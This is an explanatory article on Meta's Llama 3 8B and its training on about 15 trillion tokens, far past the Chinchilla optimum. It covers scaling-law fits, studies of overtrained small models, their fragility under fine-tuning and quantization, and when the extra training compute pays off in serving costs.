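# Llama 3 8B and the training of small models far past the Chinchilla optimum

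## What Meta reported and how it compares with the Chinchilla rule

Llama 3 8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Meta released it on 18 April 2024 alongside a 70-billion-parameter version and trained both on about 15 trillion tokens of text, an unusual amount for a model as small as the 8B. Under the Chinchilla rule, the standard guideline at the time, the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, yet Meta (2024) reported that both models kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. Depending on what "log-linearly" means, developers may be able to get a good deal more out of small models than the rule seems to suggest. The claim also matters for forecasts of AI progress, many of which assume that developers follow the rule.

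### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens used in training. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

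The loss measures how far off the model's predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. If the loss falls by 0.05, that probability rises by about a twentieth, to about 14.2%. Small differences in loss can still matter because the model makes a prediction for every token it writes.

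Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Running one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The total is roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text, and the Chinchilla study was about how to choose the balance.

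### How the Chinchilla study found the optimum

Before 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. In an influential study, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

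Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested that advice at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training tokens.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths and find the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Another was to fix the compute in advance. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and plotted final loss against size. Each budget gave a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models couldn't make good use of their text and the largest had too little text for their size. They fitted a parabola to the points to find the size with the lowest loss. This equal-compute method is perhaps the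 most widely copied, although *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabola step.

The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a fixed compute budget 6ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, one percent more parameters would cut the loss by as much as one percent more tokens, so shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps.

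All three methods led to about the same conclusion, that model size and the amount of training text should increase in roughly equal proportion. DeepMind then tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

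The published coefficients of the 2022 Chinchilla formula have a flaw that affects some of the calculations below. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. The 2022 fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagrees with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The refit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) brings the optimum back to about 20. The rule therefore still holds, but the data term in the 2022 formula is inaccurate. Fits of this kind are still widely used, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how ambiguous they can be.

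### What Meta wrote, and where 200 billion comes from

In its Llama 3 announcement, Meta puts the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training for an 8-billion-parameter model at "~200B tokens" and says that performance keeps improving even with "two orders of magnitude more data". Meta also reports that the 8B and 70B models "continued to improve log-linearly after we trained them on up to 15T ...".

At 20 tokens per parameter, the figure for an 8-billion-parameter model would be 160 billion tokens. Meta gives 200 billion and does not show how it calculated this. The likeliest explanation is that 200 billion is the figure for a slightly larger model. A year earlier, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA*, the paper on Meta's first model of that name, that the Chinchilla study recommends 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. The main table of Hoffmann and colleagues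 supports this, with 205.1 billion for that size. Touvron and colleagues also reported that their own 7-billion-parameter model kept improving after 1 trillion tokens, an observation that the Llama 3 announcement extended.

The gap between 160 and 200 billion tokens is small next to 15 trillion, but it produces two different multiples. Llama 3 8B had 75 times as much training text as Meta's figure for the optimum and 94 times as much as the rule of 20 gives. "Two orders of magnitude" rounds both up generously. The multiple of 75 is the one that spread, partly through comments by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Simon Willison passed on in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. It is different from the ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is 15 trillion divided by 8 billion.

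Training Llama 3 8B took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to 7.2 × 10^23 gives a model of about 77 billion parameters trained on 1.55 trillion tokens, which is close to DeepMind's Chinchilla in both parameters and tokens. Meta used about a fifth more compute on its 8-billion-parameter model than DeepMind used on Chinchilla, which is almost nine times the size.

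With the refitted coefficients, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for the 77-billion-parameter model and about 2.02 for the 8-billion-parameter model after 15 trillion tokens. It predicts about 2.14 for the smaller model after 200 billion tokens, so by this estimate the long training closes most of the gap to the larger model. These are predictions for DeepMind's text and tokenization, not measurements of Llama 3, and they extrapolate to 30 times the length of the longest training run used to fit the formula.

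After reporting that Llama 3 8B kept improving past 200 billion tokens, Meta concedes that larger models can reach the same performance with less training compute, but explains that people generally prefer small ones because they are cheaper to run. The Chinchilla rule never implied that a model stops learning at 20 tokens per parameter. In its formula, the penalty for finite training keeps shrinking as the number of training tokens, D, grows. On the day of the release, Karpathy wrote that the Chinchilla law "tells you the point of compute optimality", as quoted in The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*, which leaves open how far a model can go. The continued improvement of Llama 3 8B is therefore consistent with the 2022 study, and the more interesting question is how fast it improved.

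Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview timed for the release, that the company had expected the 70B model to level off more, but that "even by the end it was still learning". He thought more tokens would probably have made it "somewhat better", and said Meta stopped because it also wanted its processors for testing ideas for Llama 4. Zuckerberg gave no numbers, and his remarks are weaker evidence about the 8B model because the 70B model was trained much less far past the Chinchilla rule. At 15 trillion tokens, the 70B model had about 214 tokens per parameter, or 11 times the rule of 20, compared with 94 times for the 8B model.

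### What "log-linear" could mean

Strictly speaking, improvement is log-linear when every doubling of the training tokens brings an equal gain. It forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic token axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. The gain could be in at least three different measures, and log-linear improvement would be much more surprising in some than in others.

The line could show benchmark scores, meaning the share of test questions that the model gets right. The context somewhat favours this reading, because the announcement uses the word "performance" and the preceding paragraph is about predicting benchmark results. However, a score cannot rise above 100%, so it can only follow a straight line over a limited range. Meta also doesn't treat the straight line as a general law. In its research paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), it forecast the benchmark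 results of its largest model with an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of the correct answer to the score. An S-shaped curve is fairly straight in the middle, so a model whose scores fall in that range will look log-linear however its loss changes.

Or the line could show loss against the logarithm of tokens. This would be a real departure from the Chinchilla formula, in which each doubling multiplies the data penalty by the same fraction (0.82 with the 2022 coefficients, 0.78 with the refit) and so brings a smaller gain than the doubling before:

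| Training tokens | Fall in loss, 2022 coefficients | Fall in loss, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion to 400 billion | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 800 billion to 1.6 trillion | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 3.2 trillion to 6.4 trillion | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 7.5 trillion to 15 trillion | 0.018 | 0.009 |

These figures don't depend on the model's size, because the formula adds separate penalties for size and training. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model should therefore gain equally from doubling the training data. Experiments are needed to show whether that holds for a small model after very long training.

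If every doubling had instead lowered the loss by 0.050, as the one from 200 to 400 billion tokens did, the loss would have fallen by about 0.31 over the little more than six doublings from 200 billion to 15 trillion. But with the 2022 coefficients, the whole data penalty at 200 billion tokens is only 0.28. The loss would have fallen by that much at around 10 trillion tokens, and further training would have taken it below the minimum the formula allows for a model of that size. With the refit, this would happen at about 4.4 trillion. So if Meta meant that loss fell in a straight line over the entire range, the formula is badly wrong for long training. If it meant only the last doubling or two, the claim is compatible with almost any gentle curve, because a short piece of one looks straight.

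A third possibility is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, which people in the field also sometimes call log-linear. The Chinchilla formula gives such a line after subtracting the part of the loss that more text cannot remove. The remaining part shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling of the training text. On this reading, Meta observed what one would expect from the 2022 study, and the only new finding is that the pattern held with so much training text.

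Even on the more generous readings, in which each doubling of the training data brings an equal gain, each gain takes twice as much compute as the last. For the 8B model, going from 200 to 400 billion tokens took about 10^22 FLOP. Going from 7.5 to 15 trillion took 3.6 × 10^23, about 37 times as much and half of the total training compute. The title of the article in The Decoder gives Karpathy's suggestion that current models may be undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more. He may well be right that more training would still improve them, but that does not mean it would be the best use of the compute.

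### The missing curve

The announcement does not show which reading is right. It does not specify a metric for the log-linear claim, and it gives no training curve or intermediate scores for the 8B and 70B models. The only early results it includes are from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which was still in training. Without measurements from at least three points in a run, nobody outside Meta can tell whether improvement stayed log-linear or began to flatten.

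*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the detailed research paper Meta had promised, gives only final results for the 8B model, and those are for a later version, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July. The paper confirms that Meta trained its smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal". It also briefly mentions a Llama 3 8B that was halfway through training, which the team used to judge the value of small datasets. Meta therefore had at least one intermediate version, but the paper's account of training and its results do not include that version's benchmark scores.

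A published curve would still have needed careful reading, for two reasons. First, Meta changed the mixture of training text while training its 405-billion-parameter model, and it describes the recipes for the 8B and 70B models as similar. It added mathematics, non-English text and more recent web pages, and cut back on material that turned out to be of low quality, so some of the late improvement may come from better text rather than more of it. Second, developers gradually lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, over a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss at an early point in a much longer schedule is higher than it would be for a model whose schedule ended there. A reading at 1 trillion tokens in a 15-trillion-token run therefore understates how good a 1-trillion-token model could be and exaggerates the later gains.

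The first LLaMA paper gave more detail, plotting both the training loss and several benchmark scores over the course of training. Most of the scores rose steadily as the loss fell, though scores on SIQA, a common-sense test, fluctuated, and those on another, WinoGrande, followed the loss less closely. But the smallest model was trained on only 1 trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, less than a twelfth of the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

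## What happens to a small model as training continues

Meta published no training curve for Llama 3 8B, so the best evidence comes from researchers who trained small models for different lengths of time and released the results. In those experiments, loss keeps falling far past the Chinchilla optimum, though more and more slowly. However, developers nearly always modify a model after its main training, and some studies have found that this degrades longer-trained models more. Meta's announcement doesn't mention this problem.

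### Controlled training runs

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, never repeating any text. Loss did not level off in any of them, and the average score on a broad set of benchmarks also kept rising. But only the smallest models had very long runs:

| Model size | Most tokens per parameter |
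|---|---|
| 150 million | 10,000 |
| 370 million | 1,000 |
| 750 million | 500 |
| 1.3 billion | 250 |
| 2.5 billion | 500 |
| 6 billion | 20 |

Only two of the 47 runs used more tokens per parameter than Llama 3 8B's 1,875, and both were of the 150-million-parameter model. For the longest run, the team had to use a batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters) six times larger than in that model's other runs, so the results are not strictly comparable.

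OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 3,000 per parameter. Its developers also released versions saved during training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested those versions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and found that scores kept improving on all the benchmarks they used. Models of up to about a billion parameters can therefore keep learning at higher ratios of tokens to parameters than Meta used for the 8B.

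Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own data several times, starting with runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones, which made the curve flatter. The published coefficients of the short-run fit imply that going from 200 billion to 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.38, while those of the fit to all 47 runs imply about 0.17. These figures are approximate because the exponents are rounded to two decimals. Fitting only short runs therefore roughly doubles the predicted benefit of extra text over the range that matters for Llama 3 8B.

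None of the fits closely matched the 150-million-parameter model's long training runs. This suggests that very small models may eventually gain less than large ones from doubling the training text, contrary to the formula, but results from one model size are weak evidence.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had more success with prediction, over a narrower range. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They tried to predict the loss of the large models from five small runs. Four of these runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, which trained the 11-million-parameter model, used 320.

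For this they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of training compute, C, and tokens per parameter, M. If the exponents for size and data are equal (α = β), it becomes:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

Here a and b are constants and η is half of α. The exponent on compute does not depend on M, the number of tokens per parameter. So if a developer holds M fixed, at 20 or at 640, and scales up the model and the text together, the reducible part of the loss should shrink at the same rate with compute. Overtraining makes that part larger, but only by a constant factor. The runs followed this pattern closely, and Sardana and colleagues saw much the same up to 500 tokens per parameter. Overtraining still has diminishing returns when a developer keeps training one model of fixed size, because M rises along with compute and each additional FLOP reduces the loss by less.

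The hardest test was a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, which took about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The predicted loss was off by 0.7%, both for this model and for one with 6.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues then added a sixth, larger run to the fit and predicted the average error rate on 17 benchmark tasks. These predictions were off by 3.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The second result depended heavily on the sixth run, without which the prediction was off by 10.64%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse.

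These are good predictions, but an error of 0.7% is about as large as the gain from a late doubling of the training text. At a loss of 2.0, the error is 0.014, and the Chinchilla formula predicts that Llama 3 8B's last doubling reduced the loss by only 0.009 to 0.018. The experiments make a sudden halt in learning at these ratios unlikely, but they are not precise enough to show exactly how quickly the gains shrink.

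### Signs of diminishing returns

Later progress was slow in the much longer run of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which trained on about 11 trillion tokens, or well over 3,000 per parameter. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) plots the model's loss over the whole run. The loss fell quickly at first, changed relatively little while the learning rate stayed constant, and fell again when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. The learning rate schedule therefore accounts for some of the late improvement.

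Two developers have reported disappointing returns from more text. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen2 models (2024) compares models trained on datasets of 7 trillion and 12 trillion tokens. The team made the larger dataset by loosening its quality filter, and the model trained on it was not significantly better. This is weak evidence about training length, because the extra 5 trillion tokens were presumably lower in quality. Alibaba still used the larger dataset for its smallest Qwen2 model, which has half a billion parameters and was therefore trained on about 24,000 tokens per parameter.

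In its Gemma 2 report (2024), Google says that the latest small models need up to 15 trillion tokens to improve the state of the art by less than 1–2%, and cites Llama 3. The claim appears in the introduction without a supporting calculation, and it leads into Google's preferred alternative, distillation. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only from the token that came next. Still, Google probably wouldn't have made this claim if longer training were giving large, steady gains.

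Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found evidence of saturation in some small models, whose performance drops late in training and then stays flat. They attribute this to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. They argue that below a width of about 1,000, the final layer cannot express the full variety of predictions that the text requires. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, so this limit doesn't obviously apply to it. It may not hold for every narrow model either, because the 150-million-parameter model of Sardana and colleagues has a width of 768 and kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

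### What else changed in Llama 3

Llama 3 8B is far better than the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2, which Meta trained on only 1 and 2 trillion tokens, respectively. Sardana and colleagues warn that the Chinchilla formula would probably overestimate how much of the improvement came from the additional text.

Meta improved the training text as well as adding to it. It used Llama 2 to help build classifiers that pick out high-quality pages, and it included four times as much code as before. A small amount of well-chosen text at the end of training can also raise an 8B model's scores by more than one would expect from trillions of ordinary tokens. In one test for its Llama 3 research paper, Meta finished training an 8B model on a mixture that included practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks. Scores rose by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and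 by 6.4% on the harder MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly benefited. Meta left such questions out of the final phase for the released model, so that model didn't get this boost.

### Are current models undertrained?

Karpathy suggests that current models are undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more. He bases this on the observation that they are nowhere near convergence, the point where further training stops helping. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a factor of 100 would mean about 2,000 tokens per parameter, slightly more than Llama 3 8B had. The experiments above support his claim up to a factor of 100, since small models keep improving up to that ratio and beyond.

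If Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on 100 times as much text, or 1.5 quadrillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula with the refitted coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that its loss would have fallen by only 0.03, from 2.02 to about 2.00. (The 2022 coefficients give a drop of 0.06.) By the refit, the model's limited size accounts for about 0.17 of its loss after 15 trillion tokens, and its limited training for only 0.03. Even with unlimited text, its loss would be about 1.99, slightly worse than the 1.97 predicted for a 77-billion-parameter model trained with the compute that Meta actually used.

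This extrapolates far beyond any experiment, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the general point doesn't depend on them. Compute-optimal training stops well short of convergence by design, so Karpathy's factor doesn't measure how much training is worthwhile.

### Fine-tuning after very long training

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions. Gadre and colleagues did not establish how much of the benefit of overtraining remains after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning saved versions of three open models, choosing the best learning rate for each version.

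More training eventually made the fine-tuned OLMo-1B worse. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model with half as much training. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". They did not see it in OLMo-7B, which had also trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The ratio of tokens to parameters may explain the difference. OLMo-1B got worse at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, somewhat above the ratio for Llama 3 8B, but one model is not enough to establish a threshold.

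The saved versions also differed in learning rate, which the developers had been lowering throughout the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the parameters, the same amount of noise did more damage to models trained longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Despite this damage, more training still improved the results at first, but with enough noise or a high enough learning rate it eventually made them worse. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented this on some tasks but not others.

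The paper explains the effect with a simplified two-layer linear model, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If noise of size γ is added to each parameter after training, having learned one more feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by roughly (2dγ² − σ)σ, where d is the number of dimensions. The loss falls as long as σ is greater than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so beyond some point the extra damage from noise outweighs the benefit of learning each new one. Real language models are much more complicated, so this shows how the effect could arise but not that it must.

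### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, to make it cheaper to run. People who want a small model often want to quantize it too, so it would be awkward if long training made this harder. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that it does. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, reaching nearly 1,000 tokens per parameter, and quantized them afterwards. The added loss followed this formula:

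δ = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization, and C and the three γs are fitted constants. Since γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, the damage from quantization depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. For the smallest models at low precision, further training increased this damage by more than it improved the model, so more text made the quantized model worse.

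### The learning-rate explanation, and possible fixes

Later work suggests that much of this damage comes from lowering the learning rate at the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization stayed fairly steady over about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the learning rate came down. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, and the damage was about the same each time.

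In a repeat of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the damage again grew with the number of tokens when the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, as is usual. When the rate was held constant and lowered only late in the run, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, make the same argument about fine-tuning. In SmolLM3, the loss of abilities from fine-tuning also increased suddenly when the learning rate fell. They concede that this evidence is correlational, and most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

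The proposed cause is sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. For small changes, the added loss is about half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. Quantization and fine-tuning both move the parameters, so either one degrades a sharper model more. A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp regions because its large steps would overshoot there. Lowering the rate lets the model settle into them.

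The token count probably still matters, though less than the original papers suggested. The damage in the 70-million-parameter model grew with more text even under the late-drop schedule, and Springer and colleagues found that models became more fragile with more training even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a longer run with a gradual schedule also takes more steps at low learning rates.

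If the learning rate schedule is largely responsible, developers can change it. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without ever lowering the learning rate. The larger model had the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B. Its loss before fine-tuning was 0.127 higher than with the best conventional schedule, but its average benchmark score after fine-tuning was 1.1 points higher. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens gained 0.7 points. These gains are modest, and a developer who releases the model without fine-tuning would be worse off.

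In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the drop in learning rate but used a training method that penalises sharpness directly. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so they used it only near the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with this method. Compared with standard training, the model lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they quantized it to 4 bits. Its average score before those changes was almost the same, at 42.9 against 43.2. The method did not help when they fine-tuned the model on music data, and they don't yet know why.

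## When longer training of a smaller model pays for itself

Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a larger model could have reached the same loss with less training compute. But serving a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the compute to run. Training the smaller model for longer saves compute overall if it serves enough tokens for these savings to exceed the extra training compute.

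### Adding the cost of serving

Sardana and colleagues put both costs into one objective. For a chosen loss ℓ, they look for the model size N and training length D that minimize

6ND + 2N × D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers. A smaller N lowers both terms, but the model then needs more training text to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the loss for a fixed amount of compute, whereas here the loss is fixed and the compute varies.

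The main example in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* is a developer who plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer can match the larger model's loss. Serving the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the longer training adds about 0.7 × 10^22, for a net saving of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total.

The best design depends heavily on demand. To match a Chinchilla-style 7-billion-parameter model that will serve only 100 billion tokens, the developer should change the design only slightly, training 6 billion parameters on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the developer should train 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. This assumes that the developer can predict demand before training starts.

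### The break-even for Llama 3 8B

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for Llama 3 8B relative to a model with the same predicted loss trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens the 8B must serve to break even is its extra training compute divided by the compute it saves on each token served.

With the 2022 coefficients, the larger model with the same predicted loss has about 60 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.9 × 10^23 less than the 8B. The 8B saves 2 × (60 − 8) billion FLOP on each token served, so after about 2.8 trillion tokens it has used less compute in total.

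With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the compute-optimal model that matches the 8B's loss is much smaller, at about 33 billion parameters trained on 0.66 trillion tokens. Compared with this model, the 8B uses 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP more in training, a larger gap than before, and saves less compute on each inference token. The break-even point therefore rises to about 12 trillion inference tokens.

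Most of this difference comes from combining the rule of 20 with a formula that disagrees with it. By the 2022 coefficients, the cheapest way to train a model to this loss is to use about 89 tokens per parameter. A 60-billion-parameter model trained on 20 per parameter is therefore needlessly large and expensive to serve, which flatters the 8B. If each formula chooses its own ratio, the two answers nearly agree:

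| Coefficients | Ratio for the larger model | Equal model | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 tokens per parameter | 60 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.8 trillion tokens |
| 2022 | formula's own optimum | 26 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | 9.9 trillion tokens |
| Refit | 20 tokens per parameter | 33 billion parameters, 0.66 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Refit | formula's own optimum | 34 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens | 11 trillion tokens |

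The lowest figure is also sensitive to rounding. Restoring the decimal places that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded off raises it from 2.8 trillion to about 4.7 trillion. The better estimate is roughly 10 to 12 trillion.

Data from very long runs would probably raise the break-even point. If late training tokens help less than the formula predicts, the larger model that Llama 3 8B matches is smaller than predicted, and so cheaper to train and serve. With the larger model held at 20 tokens per parameter, Sardana and colleagues' fit to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter gives a break-even point of roughly 1.3 trillion tokens, and their fit to all 47 runs gives roughly 15 trillion. If the larger model instead uses the ratio that is optimal under each fit, the break-even point rises only from about 3 to 5 trillion. The direction is more reliable than the amounts, again because of rounding.

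### Breaking even is not the same as being the best choice

At the break-even point, Llama 3 8B takes as much total compute as the compute-optimal model, and a model between the two in size would take less than either. According to the refit, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would have the same loss. Training it and serving 12 trillion tokens would take about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 9.1 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B.

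For a given N and D, the level of demand at which no other design of equal loss is cheaper is

D_inf = 3D × [(αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β) − 1]

For a compute-optimal model, the two terms in the fraction are equal, so the answer is zero, as expected. For Llama 3 8B, it is about 69 trillion tokens with the 2022 coefficients and 190 trillion with the refit. On FLOP alone, Meta's choice makes sense only for a very widely used model.

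Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule of thumb. If a tenfold increase in training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold, total compute is lowest when a developer uses about the same amount for each. Llama 3 8B reaches that balance after serving 45 trillion tokens, because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. According to a table in the same post, overtraining can cut inference compute by up to a factor of five, using up to about 16 times the training compute. By the refit, Llama 3 8B used 5.5 times the training compute of its 33-billion-parameter equivalent for a fourfold cut in inference compute, so it is already fairly close to the fivefold limit.

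Even the highest estimate above is within reach of a popular service. Epoch AI cites a figure from Sam Altman of about 100 billion tokens a day for all of OpenAI, which would total 12 trillion in four months. Usage has grown a great deal since. In April 2026 the chip designer Reiner Pope guessed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a single frontier model might serve around 200 trillion tokens in two months. He stressed that the guess was very uncertain, and an 8-billion-parameter model is not a frontier model.

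### The comparison with Llama 2 70B

Llama 2 70B is a rough real-world check. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a sixth more training compute than Llama 3 8B used, and Llama 3 8B needs only about a ninth as much compute per token to run.

Zuckerberg told Patel that the 8B was "nearly as powerful as the biggest version of Llama-2", and corrected Patel when he later described it as better.

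That is about right for the models before post-training. In Meta's model card, Llama 3 8B scores lower than Llama 2 70B on 10 of 11 benchmarks and averages about 6 points lower across all 11. The gap is small on MMLU (66.6 against 69.7) but larger on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic (58.4 against 70.2). Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* gives leaderboard scores of 13.41 for the 8B and 18.25 for Llama 2 70B. The Chinchilla formula also predicts that the 8B's loss would be 0.03 to 0.06 higher if both models had trained on the same text.

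After post-training, Llama 3 8B overtakes Llama 2 70B. It scores higher in all five comparisons in the model card, including 62.2 against 25.6 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 68.4 against 52.9 on MMLU. Llama 2 70B scores far lower on MMLU after tuning than before, so much of the reversal must come from how Meta tuned and tested the two models.

Even comparing the models before post-training doesn't isolate the effect of training a small model for longer, because Llama 3 also had better training text and a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the new tokenizer raised the average from 3.17 to 3.94 characters of English per token, so each of the 15 trillion tokens held about a quarter more text. A fair comparison would have used a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens of Llama 3's data, which would probably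 have beaten Llama 2 70B too.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" also claims that Meta's long-trained small models "perform better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget". This is a fairly weak claim, because models with the same inference budget per token are about the same size, and nobody disputes that an 8-billion-parameter model gets better after its first 160 billion tokens.

### From FLOP to money

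Counting FLOP understates the advantage of small models, because a FLOP usually costs more in serving than in training. A processor works through many tokens at once during training, but a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the processor spends much of that time idle while the parameters load from memory.

Sardana and colleagues therefore divide each cost by hardware utilization, the share of a processor's theoretical speed that it achieves. They assume 50% utilization for training and for reading prompts, but only 1% for generating answers. For a service handling 2 trillion tokens, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that minimizes FLOP, but costs 36% more than the one that minimizes cost.

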